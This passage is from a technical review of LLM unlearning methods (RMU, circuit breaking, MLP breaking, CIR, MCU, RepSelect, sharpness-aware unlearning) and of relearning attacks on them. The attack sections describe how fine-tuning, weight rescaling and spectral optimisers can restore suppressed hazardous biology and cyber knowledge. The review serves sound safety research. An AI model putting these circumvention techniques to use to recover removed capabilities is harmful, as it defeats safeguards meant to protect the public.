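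Activation losses can miss stored knowledge too, because a weight may hold a fact that never reaches any activation. In the description of MLPs that Hong and colleagues used, an MLP's output is

$$m=\sum_i c_i v_i,$$

with value vectors $v_i$ and coefficients $c_i$. If $c_i$ is zero on every prompt about a topic, $v_i$ leaves no trace in the activations on those prompts. A loss computed from those activations has the same value whether $v_i$ is intact or erased.

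### Representation misdirection

RMU, the activation loss in Deeb and Roger's tests, pushes hidden states on forget-set text towards a random vector. For a token $t$ with hidden state $h(t)$ at a chosen layer, the forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\Big[\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\Big].$$

The developer draws the vector $u$ at random before training, and $c$ sets its length. A second term penalises changes to the hidden states on retain-set text. In the usual version, training updates only the chosen layer and the two before it, so most of the network keeps its original weights.

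If the forget loss reached zero, every forget-set token would have the same hidden state at that layer, so that state would carry no information about the text to later layers. Facts stored in the later layers would remain, but those layers would no longer receive the input that normally retrieves them. In the toy network $z=g(k_1+k_2)$, the updated layers would act as the gate and the later layers as the stores. The retain term makes this outcome more likely, since an easy way to satisfy both terms is to detect the topic and overwrite the hidden state only when the topic appears.

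In practice the loss doesn't reach zero, and a small remainder can contain a lot of information. Suppose the original hidden state $h_o$ and the target $cu$ both have length 10 and are perpendicular, so the loss starts at 200. If training changes the hidden state to $cu+0.1h_o$, the loss drops by 99.5%, to 1. Subtracting $cu$ and multiplying by ten still recovers $h_o$ exactly.

### Circuit breaking

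Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no target vector. It turns each hidden state away from the direction it had in the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CB}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\Big[\sum_{t\in x}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\langle h(t),h_o(t)\rangle}{\lVert h(t)\rVert\,\lVert h_o(t)\rVert}\Big)\Big]$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the new and original hidden states. Because of the ReLU, the loss is zero once the angle reaches 90 degrees.

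Zou and colleagues trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix $W$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. The developer can merge the adapter into $W$ before release so that nobody can simply detach it. But the merged matrix still gives the same output as $W$ for inputs in a subspace of at least 4,080 dimensions, and another adapter of the same size could in principle cancel the change.

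Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, note that training can also lower the cosine by adding a large vector in an unrelated direction. If the added vector is perpendicular to the original hidden state and ten times as long, the cosine falls from 1 to about 0.10, even though the sum still contains the whole original. They observed that activations tended to grow under cosine-based losses. Reversing the sign of every number in a hidden state would fully satisfy the loss without destroying any information. The retain term would only require the model to limit this reversal to the forgotten topic.

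### MLP breaking

Sondej and Yang proposed a replacement, MLP breaking, that makes two changes. It acts on the output $m(t)$ of an MLP, also called a feed-forward layer, before the network adds that output to the running total that passes from layer to layer. It also drops the cosine. In the form that Xiao and colleagues use, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLP}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\Big[\sum_{t\in x}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\langle m(t),m_o(t)\rangle}{\lVert m_o(t)\rVert^2}\Big)\Big],$$

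where $m_o(t)$ is the original output. Adding a perpendicular vector no longer lowers the loss, so training has to shrink or reverse the part of the output that points in the original direction. Sondej and Yang updated only MLP weights, and got their best results from layers 6 to 12 of a 32-layer model.

This applies the loss close to the weights that seem to hold most facts, but the loss still doesn't distinguish a deleted fact from a blocked one. Setting all the coefficients $c_i$ to zero on forget-set text makes the output and the loss zero, while every value vector stays intact. Gradient descent acts on both the coefficients and the value vectors, with a gradient proportional to $\langle v_i,m_o\rangle$ for $c_i$ and to $c_i m_o$ for $v_i$. As in the toy network, the starting values affect whether the content (the value vectors) or the access to it (the coefficients) changes more.

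### Relearning on Llama 3.1 8B

Xiao and colleagues used the held-out recovery test to compare RMU and MLP breaking with two output losses. They retrained on 80% of each set and tested on the other 20%. "Years" is Deeb and Roger's set of twentieth-century events. Each table entry gives accuracy after unlearning, then the peak of the smoothed accuracy curve during retraining.

| Loss | WMDP-Bio (originally 64.0%) | WMDP-Cyber (originally 57.6%) | Years (originally 68.4%) |
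|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.0% → 69.0% | 25.1% → 57.0% | 46.1% → 64.0% |
| NPO | 25.9% → 66.7% | 23.9% → 57.1% | 27.9% → 63.4% |
| RMU | 26.7% → 49.8% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP breaking | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.3% → 55.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |

After MLP breaking on biology, retraining restored about 85% of the lost accuracy. The share restored ranged from 59% to 94% across the six results for activation losses, and from 80% to over 100% for output losses. The share can exceed 100% because retraining also gives the model extra training on the material, which the original model did not get in this comparison.

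RMU on biology (62% restored) and MLP breaking on Years (59%) stand out. The RMU result is hard to interpret because RMU also lowered the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%, and a model with that much general damage would probably do worse on biology even if it still had the facts. MLP breaking on Years is better evidence of some removal because it left MMLU at 60.8%, slightly above the 58.5% left by NPO. Accuracy after retraining was 51.5%, which is 12 points lower than with NPO but still about twice what guessing would give.

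The test sets are also small. Each contains a fifth of the questions, about 29 for biology and 41 for cybersecurity, so one question can move the score by two or three points. I would not read much into the gap between RMU and MLP breaking on cybersecurity, where both models recovered nearly everything.

Xiao and colleagues did not include circuit breaking in their tests, but Sondej and Yang ran a similar attack on the same model. They applied circuit breaking to five ranges of layers in turn, and accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity questions after retraining was between 55.2% and 57.3%. The original model scored close to that, 57.6%, in Xiao and colleagues' tests, which drew on the same collection of questions. However, Sondej and Yang stopped unlearning once it raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.5%, a limit so strict that circuit breaking may never have suppressed much.

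In another experiment they allowed a rise of 3%. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell at first, then abruptly rose again during unlearning, because training on the retain set reversed the earlier unlearning. Stopping at the lowest point did not help, because the model was even less robust when they attacked it from there.

### Methods that claim erasure

Several methods from 2026 go further and try to make the forgotten material unreadable in the activations. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* introduces one called Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). During unlearning, PARS trains extra decoders to reconstruct forget-set text from hidden states, and trains the model to make them fail:

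$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|P|}\sum_{\ell\in P}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{probe}}^{(\ell)}(\theta,\phi^*)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the NPO loss, $P$ is a set of four layers, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{probe}}^{(\ell)}$ is the prediction error of the best decoder $\phi^*$ at layer $\ell$. Because of the minus sign, a higher prediction error lowers the total loss. The decoders added about two hours to training runs that otherwise took one or two.

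The paper tests relearning by fine-tuning each unlearned model on part of the forget set for 75 steps. On TOFU, the original model's answers implied the correct one 26.7% of the time. PARS lowered this to 13.0% and NPO to 18.6%, but both rose to 20.4% after relearning. RMU lowered it to 17.4%, and relearning raised it to 26.4%. PARS did better on MUSE-News, a benchmark built on news articles that scores how closely the model's continuation of an article in the forget set matches the real text. The original model scored 56.3. Relearning raised the score from 0.9 to 26.8 after PARS, and from 0.3 to 41.5 after NPO.

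So attacking the decoders slowed the return of verbatim text, at least. But the test doesn't use held-out text, so it may have retaught some of what came back. Both benchmarks also use material added by fine-tuning instead of facts from pretraining.

Another of the paper's results hints at suppression. The paper scores the probability a model gives to the least expected tokens in forget-set text, measured in standard deviations, and treats a lower score as better forgetting. The original model scored −1.8 and the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, while PARS scored −104.6. But a model that had never seen the text would hardly score that low, so PARS seems to have trained the model to treat the text as a special case.

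Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to toxic language in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. A small classifier is trained to distinguish toxic continuations from harmless ones using each token's hidden state in the last layer, while the language model is trained to make the two indistinguishable. They report that their method resisted relearning attacks using ten toxic examples and, separately, 1,000 harmless ones, while RMU, circuit breaking and output losses failed.

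That is a real relearning test, but ten examples make a weak attack, and the models were small (two versions of GPT-2 and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma). The method also acts on the last hidden state, which a single linear step turns into scores for the next token. If toxic and harmless hidden states match there, the predictions match too, so the objective is close to an output loss. Toxicity is also a tendency, and a model can stop writing insults without losing any facts, so the result is little evidence about whether the same approach would remove knowledge.

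The claim of erasure is weakest in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026), whose subtitle includes the phrase "Entity-Signature Erasure". The researchers mainly tested unlearning of famous musicians. For each musician, they took the average difference between MLP activations on prompts about that musician and activations on other prompts, and used it as the musician's signature. A temporary component then shrank hidden states along this direction, and a rank-4 adapter learned to reproduce the resulting behaviour.

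The adapter changes only attention weights and leaves the MLP weights unchanged. Its training losses act on the model's outputs, except for one that limits how far important weights move. The method therefore uses activations to choose training examples, but the lasting update is mostly output-based unlearning.

Mahmood and colleagues support their claim with prompts, token probabilities and hidden-state measurements instead of relearning tests. Adversarial prompts drew out information about the musicians 20% of the time, down from 64%, which is useful protection against prompting. However, their main "internal" measure is the probability of words associated with the musician over the first ten generated tokens, which is a property of the output. The average cosine distance between hidden states before and after unlearning was 0.043 on prompts about the musicians, about six times the distance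 on harmless prompts. But that is still a cosine similarity of about 0.96, so the hidden states pointed in almost the same direction as before. Mahmood and colleagues concede that fine-tuning might recover more, and say they do not guarantee irreversible deletion.

### What changes when the loss moves inside the network

Forgetting does generalise better with activation losses. When Sondej and Yang used an output loss that directly lowered the score of the correct answer, the model could no longer produce the answer but could still recognise it among multiple-choice options. Losses on intermediate activations suppressed both abilities. This makes sense if different question formats draw on the same activations before they lead to different outputs.

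Objectives that act on internal activations may also do less damage to ordinary text prediction. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, RMU and MLP breaking raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 13 to 36%, while gradient ascent and NPO, which act on the model's outputs, raised it by 40 to 58%. Some of this difference may come from the retain terms, however. RMU and MLP breaking were combined with a penalty on changed activations, while gradient ascent and NPO were combined with ordinary training on retained text.

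Neither advantage means that the knowledge was removed. In nearly every test of RMU and MLP breaking on pretrained facts, most of the suppressed accuracy came back, so the output claim cannot be the whole explanation. A model can block knowledge in the middle of the network as well as at the end. These results don't prove that every activation loss fails. Researchers have tested only a few, and MLP breaking on Years did somewhat better than the other tests.

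Sondej and Yang's comparison suggests that robustness also depends on which directions the weight update can use. With circuit breaking on layers 6 to 12, accuracy after relearning was 57.2%. Removing widely shared directions from each weight update, with the same loss, lowered it to 43.7%, and also switching to MLP breaking lowered it to 37.4%. Plain circuit breaking may have suppressed little to begin with, but Xiao and colleagues found a similar effect with MLP breaking, which had brought accuracy on the cybersecurity questions close to chance. Filtering its updates in the same way cut accuracy after relearning from 55.8% to 37.2%. In both cases, changing the update directions improved robustness more than moving the loss inside the network had.

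## Steering updates toward directions that relearning does not restore

Three methods from 2025 and 2026 control which directions in a network an unlearning update can change. All three are based on the view that standard unlearning mostly damages features shared by many topics, so fine-tuning on related text repairs those features and restores the forgotten facts. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* (2025), a progress report on the work behind one of the methods, describes eight months of small experiments with different losses, ablations and constraints. Nearly all the experiments raised the loss on the forget set, but fine-tuning typically restored the knowledge almost immediately.

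### A shared direction and a specific one

For example, a model with three weights could score a fact by multiplying each weight by the corresponding input number and adding the results. Fact A has the input (10, 1, 0) and fact B has (10, 0, 1). The first number represents what the two facts share, such as their subject area, while the second is specific to fact A and the third to fact B.

An ordinary gradient step that lowers A's score by 1 changes the weights by about (−0.099, −0.010, 0). Nearly all of the change is in the shared weight, so B's score also drops, by 0.99. If someone then fine-tunes the model on B alone until B's score recovers, the shared weight goes back up and A's score rises by 0.98, which undoes 98% of the unlearning.

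Now suppose the developer removes the shared part from the unlearning step. To lower A's score by 1, the step must lower the second weight by 1. B's score stays the same, so fine-tuning on B has no error to correct. The weights also move ten times as far as before, which shows that an update can be fairly large if it leaves the shared features alone.

Sondej and Yang found similar overlap in Llama 3.2 1B. The weight update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". In a linear model with that much similarity, relearning one fact would undo 71% of the forgetting of the other. The update for the Paris sentence had a similarity of 0.54 with the update for its German translation and only 0.16 with the update for its Russian translation, so unlearning a fact in English may leave much of it intact in Russian.

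### Dominant and minor components

The methods estimate the shared part with principal component analysis, because nothing in a real network marks a direction as shared or specific. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP outputs 4,096 numbers per token, which can be treated as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. The first principal component is the direction in which these points spread out most, as measured by variance. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The few components with the most variance are called dominant, and the many remaining ones are called minor.

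Xiao and colleagues computed the components from the original model's activations on the forget set, then tracked how unlearning and relearning moved the activations along each one. For a component $v_k$, they define

$$\text{recovery ratio}=\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle},$$

where $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations in the original, unlearned and relearned models. If unlearning moves an activation from 8 to 2 along a component and relearning brings it back to 7, the ratio is 5/6.

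Unlearning changed the activations mainly along the dominant components. Relearning then reversed much of that change, often more than 90%, but far less of the change along minor components. The pattern was the same for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP breaking, and for LoRA as well as full fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues approximate it as

$$\text{recovery}\approx 1-e^{-csT},$$

where $s$ is the variance along the component, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. With $cT=0.05$, relearning recovers about 99% of the change along a component with $s=100$ but only 5% along one with $s=1$.

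Such a formula can be derived for a single linear layer. Suppose unlearning has shifted the layer's weights by $e$ along an input direction with variance $s$. The average squared error in the output is then $e^2s$. Its gradient is proportional to $es$, so each relearning step removes a fraction $cs$ of the remaining shift, where $c$ is proportional to the learning rate. After $T$ small steps, about $\exp(-csT)$ of the shift is left. Relearning therefore quickly reverses shifts along directions in which the layer's inputs vary a lot across the training text, and barely changes the others.

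Sondej and colleagues found that, in biology text, the dominant components corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks" and to common words such as "the", while the minor ones responded to sentences full of narrow technical detail. They conclude that the minor components are specific to the forget set.

Their variance figures complicate this conclusion. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the top ten components accounted for 19.3% of the variance on the forget set and 4.5% on the retain set, a ratio of 4.3. For components 300 to 400, the ratio was 1.4. By this measure, the dominant components are more distinctive of the forget set than the minor ones. A safer explanation is that retained text varies very little along each minor component, so changes there do little harm.

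### CIR: filtering the update

Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which Sondej and Yang introduced in 2025, removes common directions from the weight update. For each token, a layer's update is the product of two vectors: the activation entering the layer and the gradient arriving at its output. CIR filters both:

1. Run the forget set through the model and record the two vectors for every token at each MLP layer.
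2. Compute the average and the leading principal components of each kind of vector.
3. Subtract the part of each vector that lies along the average and the leading components. Sondej and Yang used 24 components for activations and 36 for gradients.
4. Multiply what remains to get the weight update, and apply it.
5. Recompute the components after each epoch, because they drift as the model changes.

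This takes less than three seconds of GPU time per fact, a tiny amount compared with distillation.

Sondej and Yang stop unlearning once the loss on Wikipedia text has risen by 0.1%. They chose this limit because, in the 50 unlearning runs they compared, fine-tuning could usually reverse only the forgetting that came after the loss on retained text had risen by that much. They think this explains Deeb and Roger's high recovery rates, since those experiments allowed up to 5% damage.

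The explanation is plausible, but Sondej and Yang found the threshold by trial and error, and all 50 runs used variants of CIR. Under the same limit, neither circuit breaking nor gradient difference lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether forgetting produced by another method would last if that method did equally little damage.

### MCU: filtering the loss

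CIR controls how the weights move, but Xiao and colleagues found that the activations still changed mostly along dominant components. Their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), takes those components out of the loss, so that training gains nothing by changing them:

1. Before unlearning, compute the average and the leading components of the original model's activations on the forget set.
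2. During unlearning, subtract the parts of the activations that lie along these directions.
3. Apply the unlearning loss to what remains.

With MLP breaking, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\Big[\sum_{t\in x}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\langle P\,m(t),\,P\,m_o(t)\rangle}{\lVert P\,m_o(t)\rVert^2}\Big)\Big],$$

where $m$ and $m_o$ are the current and original MLP outputs and $P$ removes the chosen directions. Xiao and colleagues removed 8 directions for biology and 32 for the other datasets.

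They then ran the held-out recovery test on Llama 3.1 8B. Each entry in the table gives accuracy after unlearning, then after relearning. The last column gives MMLU after unlearning biology.

| Method | WMDP-Bio (originally 64.0%) | WMDP-Cyber (originally 57.6%) | Years (originally 68.4%) | MMLU (originally 65.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP breaking | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.3% → 55.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% | 58.7% |
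| With MCU | 29.1% → 57.5% | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.0% → 49.5% | 60.3% |
| With CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 32.7% → 39.4% | 64.8% |
| With CIR and MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 25.9% → 30.9% | 64.5% |

Relearning restored 85% of the lost biology accuracy after plain MLP breaking, 18% with CIR and 9% with both filters. The model also lost less general knowledge with the filters.

Most of the improvement comes from CIR. MCU alone helped little, perhaps because a loss on minor components can still change weights along shared directions. The choice of loss also matters. When RMU replaced MLP breaking, biology accuracy after relearning was 47.6% with CIR alone and 39.5% with CIR and MCU together.

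To check that the choice of directions matters, Xiao and colleagues kept CIR and removed an equal number of other directions from the loss. On cybersecurity, accuracy after relearning was 31.6% when they removed the average and the dominant components, 36.9% with middle-ranked components and 37.6% with random directions. CIR without MCU gave 37.2%, so removing the wrong directions had about the same result as removing none. The biology results followed the same order, at 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%.

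The biology differences are unreliable, however, because three points is roughly one question on that test. Removing two directions instead of eight raised accuracy after relearning to 36.7%, and leaving the average in the loss raised it to 35.4%. Both results are worse than CIR alone, which the theory doesn't predict. The cybersecurity result is steadier, staying between 31.3% and 33.3% whether 2 or 32 directions were removed.

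The combination also worked on other models. On the two WMDP sets, accuracy after relearning ranged from 24.3% to 28.1% for Gemma 2 9B and from 26.1% to 36.4% for Qwen3 8B. But MCU isn't always the best addition to CIR. Adding sharpness-aware minimisation instead, which makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights, lowered Llama's cybersecurity accuracy after relearning to 28.5%.

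### RepSelect: one filtered step

RepSelect, which Sondej and colleagues published in 2026, reduces unlearning to a single update:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on the forget set for one epoch, so that the model shows the unwanted behaviour more strongly.
2. With the adapter active, go through the forget set once and add up the gradient-ascent updates without applying them.
3. Split the total update for each MLP weight matrix into components with singular value decomposition. Each component pairs an input direction with an output direction and has a strength $\lambda_i$.
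4. Shrink the 512 strongest components, with the most shrinkage for the strongest.
5. Discard the adapter and apply the filtered update to the original weights.

In step 4, the filter changes an input vector $a$ to

$$a'=a-\sum_{i=1}^{512}\Big(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\Big)\langle a,v_i\rangle\,v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the input direction of component $i$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512 strengths. If $\lambda_{\min}=1$, a component of strength 100 shrinks to strength 1. RepSelect then filters the output side in the same way, which shrinks it again to 0.01. The strongest part of the ordinary update therefore becomes one of the weakest.

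The underlying loss is still gradient ascent on the model's outputs. If filtering is enough to make its effects last, that counts against the output claim, although the filter does use information from inside the network.

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three models and five datasets, using only knowledge and tendencies that the models already had. They measured the average probability that a model gave to each token of the correct answer on held-out questions. For biology in Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

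| Model | Before fine-tuning | Peak during fine-tuning on related facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% |

MMLU accuracy fell from 64.0% to 63.8%. Fine-tuning the RepSelect model on general biology or unrelated text, or rounding its weights to 4 or 8 bits, raised the answer probability by at most 0.1 points.

RepSelect's reduction after the attack was 4 to 40 times that of the best of five older methods in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. These ratios are large partly because the older methods could unlearn little within a strict limit on damage to Wikipedia predictions. But even when Sondej and colleagues relaxed the limit thirtyfold for the biology test, every older method left the answer probability above 11% after relearning.

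RepSelect did much worse on tendencies. After Llama was trained with it to unlearn encouraging animal abuse, the model gave the tokens of held-out harmful answers an average probability of 12.8%, which fine-tuning raised to 17.8%. RepSelect left the probability only about 13% lower than in the original model. Sondej and Yang had expected CIR to have this difficulty because harmful tendencies often rely on common features, which the filter protects.

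Sondej and colleagues tested the role of direction more directly by confining the update to one band of components at a time. Updates to lower-variance bands generally caused deeper forgetting, and relearning reversed less of it. They also measured how much of each update fell in the top 50 components, counting only the components they analysed in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The share was 34% for a fine-tuning attack, 33% to 41% for the older unlearning methods, and about 6% for RepSelect. This supports their diagnosis, but about two thirds of the attack's update lay outside the top 50, so an attacker can also reach the minor directions.

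*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduces K-FADE, a related method that steers updates away from directions that matter for retained text. K-FADE resisted fine-tuning on Wikipedia text better than the other methods compared, but 200 steps of fine-tuning on related documents still brought the knowledge back.

This raises a question about RepSelect, because Sondej and colleagues now recommend a variant that takes its directions from the retain set. They justify it with a similar principle, which is to reduce the forget set's influence as much as possible for a given amount of harm to retained text. Differences in the models, the strength of the update or the attack might explain why only one of the methods resisted related text, but nobody seems to have tested them side by side.

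### Whether the knowledge is gone

Accuracy after relearning was 26.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This is much better evidence of removal, by the held-out recovery test, than earlier methods produced on pretrained facts. But the test can miss facts that a method hides in separate places. This matters for CIR and MCU because they concentrate the unlearning in minor components, which tend to carry details specific to individual sentences.

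In the three-weight model, changing the second weight by −1 lowers A's score, and fine-tuning on B cannot reverse this, whether or not that weight had stored fact A. If A's score had come entirely from the shared weight, the change would add a negative contribution that cancels the shared weight's. A large model could similarly keep a fact but separately learn to suppress it. Fine-tuning on other facts would then leave the suppression in place, and the held-out test would give the same result as if the fact were gone.

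Fine-tuning the unlearned model and an oracle on the forgotten facts themselves would help distinguish these possibilities. If each fact has its own block, a few steps of this fine-tuning might remove the block. None of the papers on the three methods makes this comparison.

The relearning attacks were also small. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 100 epochs, but on only about 350 short sentences for biology. Sondej and colleagues used 10 epochs on 282 sentences. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

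Xiao and colleagues' formula predicts that a longer attack would recover more. For a component with $s=1$, it predicts 5% recovery at $cT=0.05$, 63% after twenty times as many steps and 95% after sixty times as many. They write that relearning reverses CIR's changes slowly "under a limited budget", which describes delaying the recovery of knowledge more than removing it.

The delay might be permanent because different training examples push the weights in different directions along minor components, so most of the pushes cancel. In the three-weight model, fine-tuning on B never changes the weight specific to A. This argument applies to attackers who train only on related facts. A large biology corpus would probably also mention some of the forgotten facts, and measuring how much of the improvement was new learning would require a comparison with an oracle model trained on the same corpus.

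The theory behind both arguments is a linear approximation. It assumes that activations respond in proportion to small weight changes, and that the attacker's text has the same dominant components as the forget set. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out nonlinear effects, which would matter more in a long attack. The formula also predicts only how far activations return, which may not determine whether the attacker can recover an answer.

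### Attacks designed for these methods

Xiao and colleagues also tested an attack that trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's MLP activations on part of the forget set. An attacker who had the original model would not need to do this, but it is a useful way to look for hidden knowledge. On held-out biology questions, the attack raised accuracy from 35.1% to 64.7% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, from 20.5% to 31.8% for MLP breaking with CIR, and from 23.9% to 28.0% for CIR and MCU. They call this a strictly stronger threat than ordinary relearning, but it recovered only slightly more on biology and slightly less on cybersecurity, so it adds only a little to the evidence for removal.

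Sondej and colleagues designed two attacks around RepSelect's filter. One shrinks the dominant directions in the attacker's updates, as RepSelect does in its own. The other removes the top 512 directions and trains only in the rest. Both recovered less of the biology knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning did. This is only mildly reassuring, because each attack gives up most of the directions that ordinary fine-tuning uses.

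A more worrying attacker would keep the dominant directions and speed up the minor ones. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that does this, although the paper uses it for unlearning. The update gives every component of a weight matrix's gradient the same strength, so components of strength 100 and 1 move the weights equally far. Existing optimisers such as Muon approximate this update, and an attacker could use them for relearning. The papers on CIR, MCU and RepSelect don't report such a test.

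An attacker might also change the speed of relearning by rewriting the weights, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. The attention layers of a transformer multiply two sets of values, called queries and keys. Multiplying the query weights by 32 and dividing the key weights by 32 leaves the model's outputs the same but changes the effect of each gradient step. A small BERT model that had unlearned a task took 280 steps to relearn it without this rescaling and 25 steps with it.

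The BERT comparison is a single run, and Rosati and colleagues did not test the three methods discussed here. But it shows that how slowly a model relearns can depend on how its weights are scaled as well as on what they store. Low accuracy after one attack with fixed settings is therefore weaker evidence of removal than low accuracy against attackers who can also rescale the weights and choose their optimiser.

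### Comparison with oracle and filtered models

RepSelect's answer probability of 3.8% is hard to interpret without an oracle, a model that never read the hazardous text. An oracle would still give the correct answers some probability, because many of their words are ordinary and the questions offer clues. If that probability were also 3.8% after the same fine-tuning, RepSelect would have matched the oracle on this measure, but if it were 8%, RepSelect would have trained the model to avoid the answers. Multiple-choice accuracy is also hard to interpret. In Sondej and Yang's cybersecurity test, the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the questions on which relearning raised accuracy, so some of the apparent recovery may be better guessing.

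Choi and colleagues did have an oracle, and they report that relearning attacks recover less knowledge after their updates. But they used TOFU, so the result may not apply to knowledge from pretraining.

No published experiment appears to compare CIR, MCU or RepSelect with a model pretrained on filtered data. The available comparisons, including *DETER*, use RMU as the unlearning method. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a 1.8-billion-parameter model needed 13 times fewer tokens to regain the unwanted knowledge after RMU than after training with the unwanted tokens removed. But in Xiao and colleagues' biology test, accuracy after relearning was 49.8% with RMU and 26.4% with MLP breaking, CIR and MCU, so filtering's advantage over RMU is weak evidence of its advantage over the newer methods.

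The models for a direct comparison already exist. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same 6.9-billion-parameter model, and Rosati and colleagues used both in their experiments. Someone could apply CIR or RepSelect to the unfiltered version, then fine-tune both versions on the same biology text. The comparison would need to include several rescalings, because Rosati and colleagues found that rescaling alone could make the unfiltered model relearn more slowly than the filtered one.

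## Training against simulated relearning

CIR, MCU and RepSelect estimate which directions an attacker's fine-tuning will restore. A developer can also simulate the attacker during unlearning and train the model until the simulated attack fails. The idea comes from adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs altered to cause mistakes. Here the simulated attacker alters the model's weights rather than its inputs.

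These methods train for slow relearning directly, so a model might pass a relearning test without having lost anything.

### The worst small change

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\mathcal{L}_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)\Big]$$

The forget loss $\mathcal{L}_f$ is low when the model does badly on forget-set text. The inner maximization represents an attacker who changes the weights by $\delta$, of length at most $\rho$, to recover as much of the knowledge as possible. The outer minimization adjusts the weights so that even this change recovers little.

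Finding the worst change exactly would take too long, so Fan and colleagues treat the loss as a straight line near the current weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_f(\theta+\delta)\approx\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)+\delta^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}_f(\theta).$$

The last term is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient and has the full permitted length, which gives

$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)\rVert}.$$

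The result is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that Foret and colleagues had designed to help models generalise. Each update has two steps:

1. Move the weights temporarily from $\theta$ to $\theta+\delta^*$, where the attacker would take them.
2. Compute the gradient of the forget loss there, go back to $\theta$, and apply that gradient together with the one for the retain loss.

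Putting $\delta^*$ into the straight-line approximation turns the forget loss into $\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)+\rho\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)\rVert$. SAM therefore penalises steep slopes in the forget loss, where a small step helps an attacker most.

In the toy network $z=g(k_1+k_2)$, this penalty would encourage removal. With the gate closed ($g=0$) and stores that add up to 5.83, an attacker who can move the weights by 0.1 can raise the output to about 0.58. With the gate open ($g=1$) and the stores empty, the same attacker can raise it to only about 0.14.

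### First results with sharpness-aware unlearning

Fan and colleagues used NPO, with and without SAM, to unlearn biology from Zephyr-7B-beta. They then fine-tuned the models on small numbers of forget-set examples. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

| Fine-tuning | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one epoch | 43% | 30% |
| 20 examples, three epochs | 63% | 41% |
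| 60 examples, one epoch | 63% | 55% |

The plain NPO model recovered to 63%, almost its accuracy before unlearning. SAM slowed recovery in every test, but the SAM model scored 42% on MMLU instead of 44%. SAM's advantage also shrank as the number of examples grew. With 60 examples, the SAM model regained 29 points and the plain model regained 37.

Fan and colleagues also tried four other ways of smoothing the forget loss, including adding random noise to the weights and averaging them over the course of training. All four helped, but less than SAM, with accuracies of 57% to 60% after fine-tuning on 60 examples. SAM also made gradient difference and RMU more resistant to relearning. RMU with SAM was still less resistant than NPO with SAM, which Fan and colleagues attribute to RMU changing only three layers while an attacker can change them all.

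The simulated attacker is very weak. Fan and colleagues set $\rho$, the limit on the length of the weight change, to 0.01. A value of 0.001 gave little protection, and 0.1 interfered with the unlearning itself. Changing each of 7 billion weights by one millionth is a move of length 0.08, eight times the limit. Real fine-tuning soon leaves the region in which SAM searches for the worst change, so lasting protection depends on the loss staying flat well beyond that region, which the objective does not ensure.

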